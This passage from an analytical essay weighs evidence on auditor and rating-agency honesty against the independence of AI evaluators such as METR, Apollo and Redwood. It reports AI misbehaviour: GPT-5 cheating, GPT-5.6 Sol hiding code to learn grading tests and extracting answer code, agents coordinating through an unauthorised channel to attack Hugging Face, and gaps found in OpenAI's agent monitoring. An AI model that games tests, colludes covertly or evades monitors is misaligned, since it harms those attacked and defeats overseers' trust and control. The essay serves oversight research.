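| Likelihood ratio of a report of compliance | at most about 1.5 | at most about 7 |

The ratios are upper limits because they rest on the assumption that auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation. Under the old system, a report of compliance should therefore have changed a reader's estimate only slightly, if at all. Under the new system, it was fairly good evidence of compliance, even though auditors still made some false reports.

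The change was not due to better auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a plant complied under the new system than under the old one. Firms that filed false reports for their own clients were much more truthful when the plant had not hired them.

The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of this figure, which falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the limits barely changed, because the reductions came from the plants furthest above them. Those plants were the most likely to be punished after an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times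 the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. The timing suggests that the bonus for accuracy mattered, since the pollution auditors reported jumped when the bonus began at the start of the second year. But the researchers did not randomise the bonus separately from the other reforms, and something else might have changed then. The experiment also lasted only two years, and they warn that backcheckers could eventually start colluding with auditors.

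### Credit ratings when reputation was at stake

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), the two largest credit rating agencies, had much more public reputations to protect than the audit firms in Gujarat, whose honesty few people outside the state would have known or cared about. The agencies rate how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Companies have mostly paid for their own ratings since the early 1970s, around the time that cheap photocopying let investors share ratings without buying them. Thomas McGuire, a former executive vice president of Moody's, said in 1995 that the agency's track record was its "bread and butter".

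Covitz and Harrison (2004), in *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation*, used about 2,000 rating changes and the prices of the companies' bonds to test whether conflicts of interest influence rating agencies. An agency that wants to please a client can delay a downgrade, but investors may notice the client's troubles anyway and sell its bonds, so they examined how far the bond market had anticipated downgrades. They found no important influence from conflicts of interest and concluded that the agencies mainly acted to protect their reputations.

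Their data ran from 1997 to 2002, when Moody's and S&P had only begun to face serious competition from a third agency, Fitch. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied what happened as Fitch grew. Fitch's share of ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. It grew much faster in some industries than in others, so they could compare the ratings that Moody's and S&P gave under strong and weak competition between 1995 and 2006.

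Becker and Milbourn found that ratings were higher where Fitch had a larger share of the market. An increase of one standard deviation in its share went with a rating one step higher for about one firm in five. The estimate fell to one in nine after they accounted for fixed differences between firms and changes in their finances. As Fitch's share grew, ratings also became less closely related to bond yields, the returns investors demand.

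The effect on default prediction was larger. Where Fitch's share was low, firms that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch's share was high. Becker and Milbourn think the most probable reason is that competition reduced the future profits an agency could earn by protecting its reputation.

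The finding is disputed. Fitch may have expanded most in industries where ratings would have risen anyway. Becker and Milbourn tried to rule this out, for example by predicting Fitch's later growth from its 1995 market share alone. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) controlled for unobserved features of each industry and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings.

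Evidence from other markets is mixed. HKUST's *Market Power and Credit Ratings Globally and Japan* (2023) describes a study in which S&P's ratings of Japanese firms rose, relative to its ratings of firms in other countries, after a local competitor gained official recognition from US regulators. This supports Becker and Milbourn. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that, between 2000 and 2016, S&P and Moody's rated government debt higher after Fitch gained market share, but lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. Pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

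So concern for their reputations probably restrained the agencies when they rated companies, though economists still disagree about how much competition weakened that restraint. None of these studies covers the ratings that failed most conspicuously in the 2008 financial crisis.

### The ratings that failed in 2008

Those were ratings of structured products, securities that banks built from pools of mortgages and other debts. The same agencies rated them under the same business model, but control of the information differed in an important way.

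Moody's and S&P had a policy of rating essentially every taxable corporate bond sold to the public in the United States, whether or not the issuer paid. They could do this because companies publish detailed financial accounts. A company that disliked its rating gained little by refusing to pay, since the agency would publish the rating anyway. Several studies that Becker and Milbourn review found no sign of companies shopping for favourable ratings in this market. Issuers of structured products, however, could prevent an agency from rating those products by withholding information.

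An evaluator can test a released AI model without asking anyone, much as an agency can rate a company from its accounts. An unreleased model is closer to a structured product, because the evaluator needs the developer's cooperation. But the agencies considered a company's private information only if it paid them, so an unsolicited rating used less evidence. An AI evaluator that works without the developer's cooperation also has less evidence to use.

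Moody's revenue grew from $457 million in 1997 to $2,259 million in 2007, and Becker and Milbourn attribute the rating industry's extra profits mainly to structured products. Moody's employees later testified to Congress that after the company listed its shares, it pushed staff to put revenue and market share ahead of its reputation. Their testimony fits the prediction by Mathis and colleagues that concern for reputation stops keeping an agency honest once complex products bring in a large enough share of its income, though the employees may also have wanted to shift blame to their managers.

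Two studies that Duflo and colleagues summarise provide better evidence than testimony. In one, Griffin and Tang examined a rating agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them, so the agency's own staff could have produced better ratings. The difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

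Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This suggests that payment affects ratings even for ordinary companies, and that Covitz and Harrison's result does not settle the question of conflicts of interest.

### The cost of being caught

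Defenders of vetted reports expect evaluators to stay honest because exposure would ruin them. The fall of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shows that exposure can ruin an auditor. Koivula and Tlaie recount that Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. In 2002, after Enron collapsed, a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice. The firm stopped auditing public companies, and its other clients had to find new auditors, whatever the quality of their own accounts. The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the business.

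Andersen lost almost everything an auditor can lose, and the risk of that loss had not kept the firm honest. Its partners may have thought that nobody would find out, or those who handled Enron may have had more to gain by keeping the client than they personally stood to lose if the firm failed.

Andersen's fall is also a poor test of how much investors value an auditor's reputation. Shareholders in the United States can sue an auditor that missed a fraud, so an audit by a rich firm is partly insurance. When Andersen collapsed, investors in its other clients had less reason to trust those companies' accounts, but they had also lost a firm they could sue. A fall in those companies' share prices could have had either cause.

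A German scandal is more informative because German law long protected auditors from most such lawsuits. In *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?*, Weber, Willenborg and Zhang (2008) studied ComROAD, a listed company whose accounting fraud became public in the early 2000s. KPMG, one of the world's largest accounting firms, was its auditor. As news of the scandal came out, shares in KPMG's other German clients fell about 3% more than market movements would explain. The losses were larger at companies that probably needed a good audit more.

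More clients than usual also left KPMG that year, mostly small companies that, like ComROAD, had recently gone public. Weber and colleagues conclude that reputation does support audit quality, though they say earlier research and recent events had provided little evidence for this.

KPMG, unlike Andersen, survived. A checker that expects to keep most of its clients has less reason to fear exposure. If the evaluator in the earlier example would lose only half of its future work if exposed, the chance of exposure needed to keep it honest would double, from 20% to 40%.

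### Whether punishment deterred anyone

Weber and colleagues measured what KPMG and its clients lost once the fraud was public. Their results are good evidence that investors punish an auditor, but not that fear of punishment had made KPMG or other auditors more careful beforehand. Studies of scandals cannot easily show deterrence, because they start with cases in which it failed. If fear of Andersen's fate led other auditors to refuse a client's request, there was no scandal for researchers to study.

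Later scandals at least show that deterrence was incomplete. The rating agencies' failures came to light just six years after Andersen's collapse. Wirecard, a German payments company audited by EY, became insolvent in 2020 after an accounting fraud. According to Heuking's *Auditor liability in the Wirecard case* (2025), a law firm's newsletter article, thousands of investors were still seeking damages in March 2025. A Bavarian court had just refused to rule in a test case on the conditions for claims against EY, and the investors' remaining hope was the Federal Court of Justice.

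Managers in Germany who misled investors also faced little risk in civil court, at least when ComROAD collapsed. Ryan's *Understanding Director & Officer Liability in Germany for Dissemination of False Information* reviewed that case and four others and found very little personal civil liability, and quite possibly none, although courts could impose limited criminal penalties.

Governments responded to the scandals by tightening supervision, but they still let companies hire their own auditors and rating agencies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created a body that decides who may audit public companies, and that investigates and fines auditors. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported a rule that would have forced companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt it. In 2008, New York's attorney general got rating agencies to agree to charge issuers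 upfront for ratings, but issuers could still choose which agency to approach next time.

Gujarat offers a better test of deterrence because the researchers observed auditors who had not been caught. Under the old system, the regulator could end an auditor's career for false reporting, but auditors falsified reports anyway because hardly anyone checked them. Under the new system, each reading had a one in five chance of being rechecked. Auditors reported more pollution from the start, even though nobody announced a penalty for inaccuracy in the first year.

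Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system soon after a backcheck at one of their client plants in that group. Duflo and colleagues treat this as tentative evidence that the auditors had realised someone might check those plants too. The chance of being caught seems to have mattered more than the severity of the punishment, though random assignment and better pay probably explain part of the first-year improvement.

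The record of Andersen and the rating agencies is discouraging for anyone who relies mainly on an evaluator's fear for its reputation to keep its reports honest. Those firms had a great deal to lose, as METR would if someone showed that it had slanted a report.

### Which conditions AI evaluation has

Several conditions went with more honest reporting in these markets. AI evaluation has some of them, mostly for models that the public can already use:

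| Condition | Supporting evidence | Does AI evaluation have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the company chooses the checker | Gujarat, as part of the package | Not for unreleased models, since developers decide whom to invite |
| The company does not pay the checker | Gujarat, and issuer-paid compared with investor-paid ratings | Yes for METR, but Apollo Research generally charges for its work |
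| Someone else repeats a random sample of measurements | Gujarat | No, though outsiders can rerun some tests after release |
| The checker can publish without the company's cooperation | Corporate bonds, compared with structured products | Yes for released models, but not for most internal evidence |
| Users soon learn whether the checker was right | Share analysts, compared with rating agencies | Yes for many test scores, but seldom for judgments about catastrophic risk |
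| A regulator supervises the checkers | Ratings of government debt | Hardly at all so far |

Becker and Milbourn cite research in which competition improved share analysts' forecasts. Investors pay these analysts indirectly and can judge a short-term forecast within months. Rating agencies first rate many corporate bonds ten or even twenty years before the debt is due, so investors may wait a long time to find out whether a rating was sound. The two professions differ both in how they are paid and in how soon their work can be judged, so the comparison cannot show which difference matters more.

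The biggest difference between these checkers and an evaluator such as METR is who pays them. A Gujarat auditor risked losing the client paying for the audit if it told the truth, and saved money if it skipped the measurements. METR has neither reason to mislead. Donors pay it to find things out, and its criticism of Anthropic did not end its access. The rate of false reporting in Gujarat, or anything close to it, would therefore be a bad estimate for METR. The comparison with Gujarat is fairer for a small evaluator that depends on contracts from one or two developers.

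But even without a fee, the developer still chooses the evaluator. Duflo and colleagues point out that if a central fund had paid the auditors but plants had still chosen them, plants could have kept shopping for lenient ones. An evaluator that charges nothing and waits for an invitation is in much the same position, except that it depends on the developer for access rather than a fee. The experiment did not include centrally paid auditors chosen by plants, so nobody knows how much of the improvement would have remained under that arrangement. Strobl and Xia's comparison suggests that the source of payment matters in its own right, which is some reason to expect unpaid evaluators to be more candid than paid ones.

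Some companies want honest inspectors. Koivula and Tlaie describe how more than twenty entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect steam boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865, the origin of today's TÜV inspection companies. The association also insured the boilers, so it would presumably have lost money by passing a dangerous one. The owners stood to lose their property in an explosion. An AI developer also has reason to find out whether its model is dangerous, but it would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe, and its evaluators do not insure anyone against one.

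Dishonesty would also be harder to detect in AI evaluation than it was in Gujarat, where auditors revealed theirs by reporting hundreds of readings just below a published limit. AI evaluators issue far fewer reports, often without any agreed limit, so slanted reports would not show such a pattern.

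## What developer review has changed in AI reports, and what readers were told

Nobody has rechecked a sample of AI evaluators' reports as researchers in Gujarat did with auditors' readings. The next best evidence is what evaluators have disclosed about their dealings with developers before publication. Between August 2025 and October 2026, METR published a series of reports that a developer had read first, and it usually told readers something about the result of the review. Most of the changes it disclosed are small. Its disclosures did not improve steadily, and in August 2026 it acknowledged the kind of tone edits that it had said were not made to its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

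### GPT-5 and gpt-oss

OpenAI reviewed METR's report on GPT-5 before its publication in August 2025. METR also asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist" to help determine whether the test results could be misleading, for instance because the model was underperforming on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident in the results.

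Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions in a comment on the forum LessWrong. METR removed details and specific wording from the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had given OpenAI on August 1. Sato said the redactions didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that it was reasonable for OpenAI to review a public report that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

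Even if he was right, the redactions made it harder for other researchers to test METR's judgment that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming strategically. METR had relied on OpenAI's answers and the model's reasoning, and without the full answers and longer extracts of the reasoning, readers had to take more of that judgment on trust. A redaction can therefore weaken a conclusion's value as evidence without changing the conclusion. METR did disclose that it had found many instances of GPT-5 cheating when it reviewed the reasoning.

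In October 2025, METR published its review of OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss-120b under similar terms. It again reported no change to its conclusions or takeaways, but disclosed one material edit. METR had asked OpenAI for clear criteria for "High" capability, and its description of OpenAI's response originally mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it considers the content of drafts confidential.

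METR told readers what the missing passage was about, who wanted it removed and why. No other redaction notice in this series explains a specific edit so well. The edit shows how an ordinary confidentiality rule can affect a criticism about safety, because the removed comparison between the draft and the published paper concerned the recommendation on which METR was least satisfied. Readers can't tell how much the removal weakened METR's criticism. The comparison would have made it much stronger if the draft contained criteria that the published paper left out, but would have added very little if the two versions differed only in wording.

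OpenAI let through criticism that a company using its approval right to protect its image would have had good reason to remove. METR reported that OpenAI had first described its decisions as the product of a "holistic process", and had mentioned its undisclosed thresholds only when METR raised the matter again. METR also kept its own count of how many of its 17 recommendations OpenAI had adopted. OpenAI's model card put the number at nine, but the figures in METR's table add up to eight, presumably because METR thought OpenAI had only partly addressed the recommendation about criteria.

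### Anthropic's sabotage risk report

Later in October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) set out Anthropic's case that its models posed very little risk of sabotage. Anthropic published it with an internal review and one by METR.

The most important redactions here were in Anthropic's own report. METR saw both the redacted and unredacted versions, and Anthropic asked it to comment publicly on what kind of material was missing, whether the stated reasons for the redactions were good, whether Anthropic had fairly balanced its own interests against the public's, and whether any of the missing material was relevant to METR's disagreements with the report.

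METR found that the redactions were fairly small and that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. It agreed that they covered only information that could help someone misuse a model or that was commercially sensitive. One group did matter to METR's assessment. These redactions concerned how much more capable Claude Opus 4 was than an earlier model, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this material. The final version included some details about Opus 4.1 and a statement that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute (the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms).

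Readers still had to trust METR, but METR was vouching for someone else's redactions. When METR writes that OpenAI's review did not affect METR's conclusions, however, it is judging edits that it agreed to make.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but several disagreements remained. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of misaligned reasoning "instinctually", without writing it down where Anthropic's tests would find it. It also thought Anthropic might be overconfident in its ability to monitor the model reliably. METR published the questions on its checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

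An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones, while the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR says the numbers fell because Anthropic's published report dealt with many of the problems METR had raised, and that some issues in the final list were new. The totals can't confirm this, since they could also fall if a developer pressured its reviewer.

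METR made the effects of developer review much easier to check in 2026. In March, METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February 11 and March 3 versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed. It did the same in May with its criticism of Anthropic's section on automated AI research. Readers can compare both versions to see whether a criticism disappeared because Anthropic changed its argument or for no visible reason.

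### Unverified assurances and the report on Sol

In November 2025, METR reported on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, and again noted that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on GPT-5. That conclusion rested partly on statements from OpenAI, which METR summarised in a table. For example, OpenAI said it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities and knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results. METR told readers that it had not independently verified any of these statements and was assuming they were true.

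A caveat of this kind can cover the assumptions behind a safety argument, as one entry in the table shows. METR estimated that the most capable agents OpenAI might have by April 2026 would have a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes. This was below the 20 hours that METR used as an upper bound in arguing that catastrophic risk over the period was very low. The table's only information on whether the assumptions behind that bound were reasonable is that OpenAI shared confidential information related to them. Readers can see where private information enters the argument but cannot judge what it contributes.

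The METR pilot that led to the Frontier Risk Report in May 2026 told readers less about its redactions. METR marked only those it judged highly relevant, and acknowledged that a number of interesting details supporting its key claims were removed without meeting that standard, so readers couldn't see where they had been. Each detail may have been trivial, but removing several could make a claim look less well supported than it was and lead readers to underrate METR's evidence.

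METR's report on Sol came a month later. It included a very unflattering result, the model's record rate of detected cheating, and described how Sol cheated. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use to grade it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR added that its own prompts and task instructions might have influenced the rate, and it would not endorse any of its three estimates of Sol's time horizon.

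OpenAI let all of this stand. METR said it had made no problematic changes but, unlike in the gpt-oss review, did not say whether it had made changes it considered harmless. In the gpt-oss review, METR had removed a comparison with a draft, and people would probably have disagreed about whether that change was harmless.

### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let outside researchers examine what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research and was on contract to METR.

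They spent six days on OpenAI's premises instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice, first to answer questions about its data and then to give them a much fuller set of transcripts. They took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI set the period in scope as June 26 to July 13, which excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The two sides also agreed not to cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or how good its own investigation and planned fixes were. METR had called for a much broader investigation. According to The Decoder, it wanted independent researchers to look for root causes in a model's training and assess the developer's countermeasures. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower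 investigation could establish basic facts sooner.

The investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said it had deactivated that model and closed it to its own researchers too. They could request data from OpenAI but not search its systems directly, and they spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues said they noticed no cases of Sol lying in its analysis but were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

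OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. Readers were told on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions.

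Besides influencing the redactions, OpenAI gave feedback that led the investigators to change the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone." In a footnote, they explained that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They said these considerations affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive claims.

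That footnote is the best evidence so far that relationships with developers influence what evaluators write. It supports the milder version of the critics' charge, that evaluators soften their wording. The motive was partly public-spirited, since outsiders would learn less if developers stopped inviting them. But readers trying to judge how alarmed to be see the same wording whatever the motive.

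One of the investigators was much blunter in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling the attack "an absolutely wild incident" and a major warning shot that might be the last. OpenAI's control over the report did not keep the investigator from saying something stronger in public. The post does not show that OpenAI's feedback toned the report down, because people usually write more freely on their own blogs than in joint reports.

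The report still contained the damaging findings that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and around 700 had joined the attack. Its caveats also helped critics. Mother Jones relied on two limitations the investigators had disclosed, the short time on site and the heavy use of AI agents, when it wrote that the investigation was not "exactly a complete study".

### The pilot inside OpenAI

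While that investigation was under way, METR and Redwood were also testing deeper access at OpenAI, in a pilot that ran from July 21 to August 11. They published nothing about it until October 22. According to a Reuters story carried by CNA, each organisation sent one researcher, who could use OpenAI's internal code and documentation and speak with some of its technical staff. The researchers had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

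The evaluators found several new vulnerabilities in the internal system that OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. This time, the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

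A detailed account of weaknesses in a monitoring system could help someone exploit them, so there is a reasonable case for keeping the long report private. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relays a CNBC story, also reports that the evaluators never meant the pilot to provide full public transparency. The case for not telling readers about the redactions is weaker, because a notice that OpenAI had removed two passages on security grounds, and that neither changed the overall picture, would have been little use to an attacker. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

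The pilot therefore combined unusually deep access with some of the weakest disclosure in METR's record. Readers learned that OpenAI's monitoring had serious gaps, but not whether the summary left out anything worse.

### The October dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The reason for the firings is disputed, which matters because evaluators learn a good deal from a developer's staff, who may say less if they think talking to outsiders could get them fired.

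*OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes Korbak's account in full. He said OpenAI told him he was being fired because of how he had communicated with METR. He also said that nobody told him what he had said or when, that OpenAI put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the true reason was that he had spent months warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ, 2026) reports that he called the firings "pretextual".

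OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement included in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said that an internal investigation had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private. According to people familiar with the matter cited by The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

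Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has published no evidence and the researchers may not know everything its investigation found. If the researchers leaked secrets, OpenAI was enforcing the confidentiality that makes it willing to admit evaluators, but if they didn't, it punished people for helping evaluators. Either way, its remaining staff know that three colleagues who were close to outside safety work lost their jobs and say they never got a proper explanation. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reports that, in their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the three said they feared the company's statements about the firings had already discouraged colleagues from speaking freely. No one has measured whether this happened.

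Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI still named METR as one of its four embedded assessors in November, though METR got a narrower assessment than it had proposed. Any effect on staff would be harder to see, because an evaluator can disclose that it had six days on site or could publish only thirty extracts, but not what an employee decided not to mention.

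### What the caveats leave out

Taken together, the reports show how much the disclosures vary:

| Report | What the developer could do | What readers learned about changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Review and approve | A list of three kinds of redaction, in a forum comment |
| gpt-oss | Review and approve | One material edit, with its subject and the reason |
| Anthropic's sabotage report | Redact its own report and keep its answers to METR private | METR's opinion of the redactions, and totals for the issues in two versions of its review |
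| GPT-5.6 Sol | Review and approve | No changes that METR considered problematic |
| Hugging Face | Redact non-public information | Important redactions, and the fact that feedback had affected emphasis and tone |
| METR and Redwood pilot | Redact the public summary | That OpenAI had a right to redact, but not what it redacted |

METR never reported that a developer had made it change a conclusion, and in the GPT-5, gpt-oss and Sol reports it stated that review had not changed its conclusions. This is some evidence that OpenAI does not routinely rewrite findings, but three reports cannot show that it never does. If review changed the conclusions of half of all reports, and each case were independent, the chance of all three being unchanged would be one in eight. If it changed a quarter of them, the chance would be about 42%.

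The table also omits the most worrying cases, because it includes only evaluations in which the two sides agreed on a text. If OpenAI had demanded a change of conclusion and METR had refused, OpenAI could have blocked the report, at least where it relied on non-public information. The earlier arithmetic on missing reports showed why such omissions matter when readers don't know how many evaluations took place.

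Almost everything readers know about these reviews also comes from the evaluator. The people who judged whether a change was problematic had themselves agreed to make it, and calling it harmless protected both their reputation for independence and their relationship with the developer. METR's disclosures are more credible because some were embarrassing. It volunteered, for example, that concern for its relationships had affected its editing. Still, its assurances are much stronger on whether a finding changed, which its staff can establish by comparing drafts, than on emphasis and tone. The Hugging Face investigators could sincerely stand by their claims and still not know how differently they would have written the report for a company they did not expect to deal with again.

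An evaluator may need the developer's approval to publish a caveat. METR and Redwood obtained permission in advance to describe the terms of the Hugging Face investigation, but they were not free to disclose redactions in the pilot. A less well-known evaluator whose contract keeps its own terms confidential, as OpenAI's published excerpts do, might not be able to publish an independence note at all. The absence of a caveat therefore does not show that the developer's review changed nothing. Readers also learn little from a reassuring caveat unless the evaluator was free to publish an alarming one, and the reports themselves cannot certify safety for the same reason.

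### Whether readers discount enough

Defenders expect readers to allow for an evaluator's situation once the evaluator has disclosed it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested that expectation in an experiment on conflicts of interest. According to *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, some participants advised others on the value of a jar of coins. The experimenters gave some advisers an incentive to push the estimate up, and told some of the listeners about that incentive.

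Even when listeners knew about an adviser's conflict of interest, they generally did not discount the biased advice as much as they should have. Disclosure could also make the advice more biased. Cain and colleagues explain that advisers felt morally free to exaggerate because they had given fair warning. Advisers also had a strategic reason to exaggerate, since doing so could offset the discount they expected listeners to apply.

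Together, these effects can leave listeners worse off than if the conflict had not been disclosed. Suppose (with invented numbers) that an adviser with an undisclosed conflict overstates the value of the jar by $4, and the listener believes it. After disclosure, the adviser overstates it by $8, and the listener subtracts $3 to allow for the conflict, which leaves the listener's estimate $5 too high instead of $4.

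Unlike these advisers, METR has a reputation to protect, publishes far more than a single number, and produces some results that other researchers can check. There is also no evidence that METR writes more favourably because it has included an independence note. But the moral licence that Cain and colleagues describe does not require dishonesty. A report writer who has told readers that the developer reviewed the text may find it easier to accept softer wording. The finding about listeners applies more directly. METR did not say in its independence note for Sol how much readers should discount the report, and probably could not have, so they had to judge that themselves. The experiment suggests that they will probably discount it too little.

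Disclosure has had mixed results outside the laboratory too. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reviews research on laws that require drug companies to reveal their payments to doctors. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug, both branded and generic. The 2012 federal law had little effect on average payments, but companies ended up paying more money to fewer doctors. In states that posted payments publicly, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more. So disclosure changes behaviour, but it may do least to restrain people with the largest conflicts of interest.

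*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found that disclosing a conflict of interest backfires when listeners don't discount the biased advice enough. Listeners did better when they saw biased and unbiased advice side by side. For an AI model, this would mean setting the vetted report beside one that the developer never reviewed, such as another team's tests of the released version. Readers could then see how much the two differed. They could do this for a benchmark score or a cheating rate, but not for what METR saw inside OpenAI, because nobody has published an unvetted account of it.

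## Terms and audit standards that limit the developer's control

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI accepted terms that let some evaluators tell readers much more about what a developer removes from their reports. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings, and OpenAI agreed not to ask Apollo Research for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both companies still choose their evaluators and can still remove confidential evidence.

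### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced the first phase of its embedded assessments on November 16. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it said the programme supported its commitments under the White House accord it had signed in September. The four assessors have quite different jobs:

- Apollo Research will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment.
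- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It has also preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models late in training.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will use its software to monitor and debug training runs.

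OpenAI says the main audience for Goodfire's work is its own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to help with internal testing than to an outside check.

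### What Apollo may publish

Apollo's assessment covers four claims: that training did not give models an incentive for subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The assessment follows Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which proposes that evaluators verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report the results publicly. Fixing the claims in advance makes it harder for either side to replace an awkward question with an easier one. Apollo could refute the third claim with one clear case of attempted subversion, whereas even a long search that found nothing would only support it.

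Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and one on the other three claims. Each will list the questions Apollo could not assess. According to Apollo's summary of the terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

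The ban on redacting a finding because it is unfavourable limits OpenAI's reasons for redacting more than it limits what OpenAI can redact. OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove the evidence for an embarrassing finding if that evidence was also a trade secret. Apollo would still publish its conclusion, but readers would have to take Apollo's word for most of the supporting evidence.

In the earlier example with 100 models, a favourable report that readers could check raised the probability of safety from 0.8 to 0.947. Suppose that OpenAI redacts the evidence, and that readers think there is a one in five chance (an invented figure) that the evaluator would have reached a favourable conclusion whatever the evidence was. The report then raises the probability only to 0.911. Readers who see a redaction notice can tell that they should make this adjustment, but its size depends on how far they trust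 Apollo.

### Statements from employees

The terms are stricter about what Apollo learns in conversations with OpenAI's staff. Apollo can publish this information only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for two weeks, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records. If it finds one, it no longer needs the engineer's word. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. OpenAI has a fair reason to want this rule, because an employee may be wrong or may know only part of what happened. But the rule also lets the company under assessment keep a true statement out of the report if there is no other proof of it.

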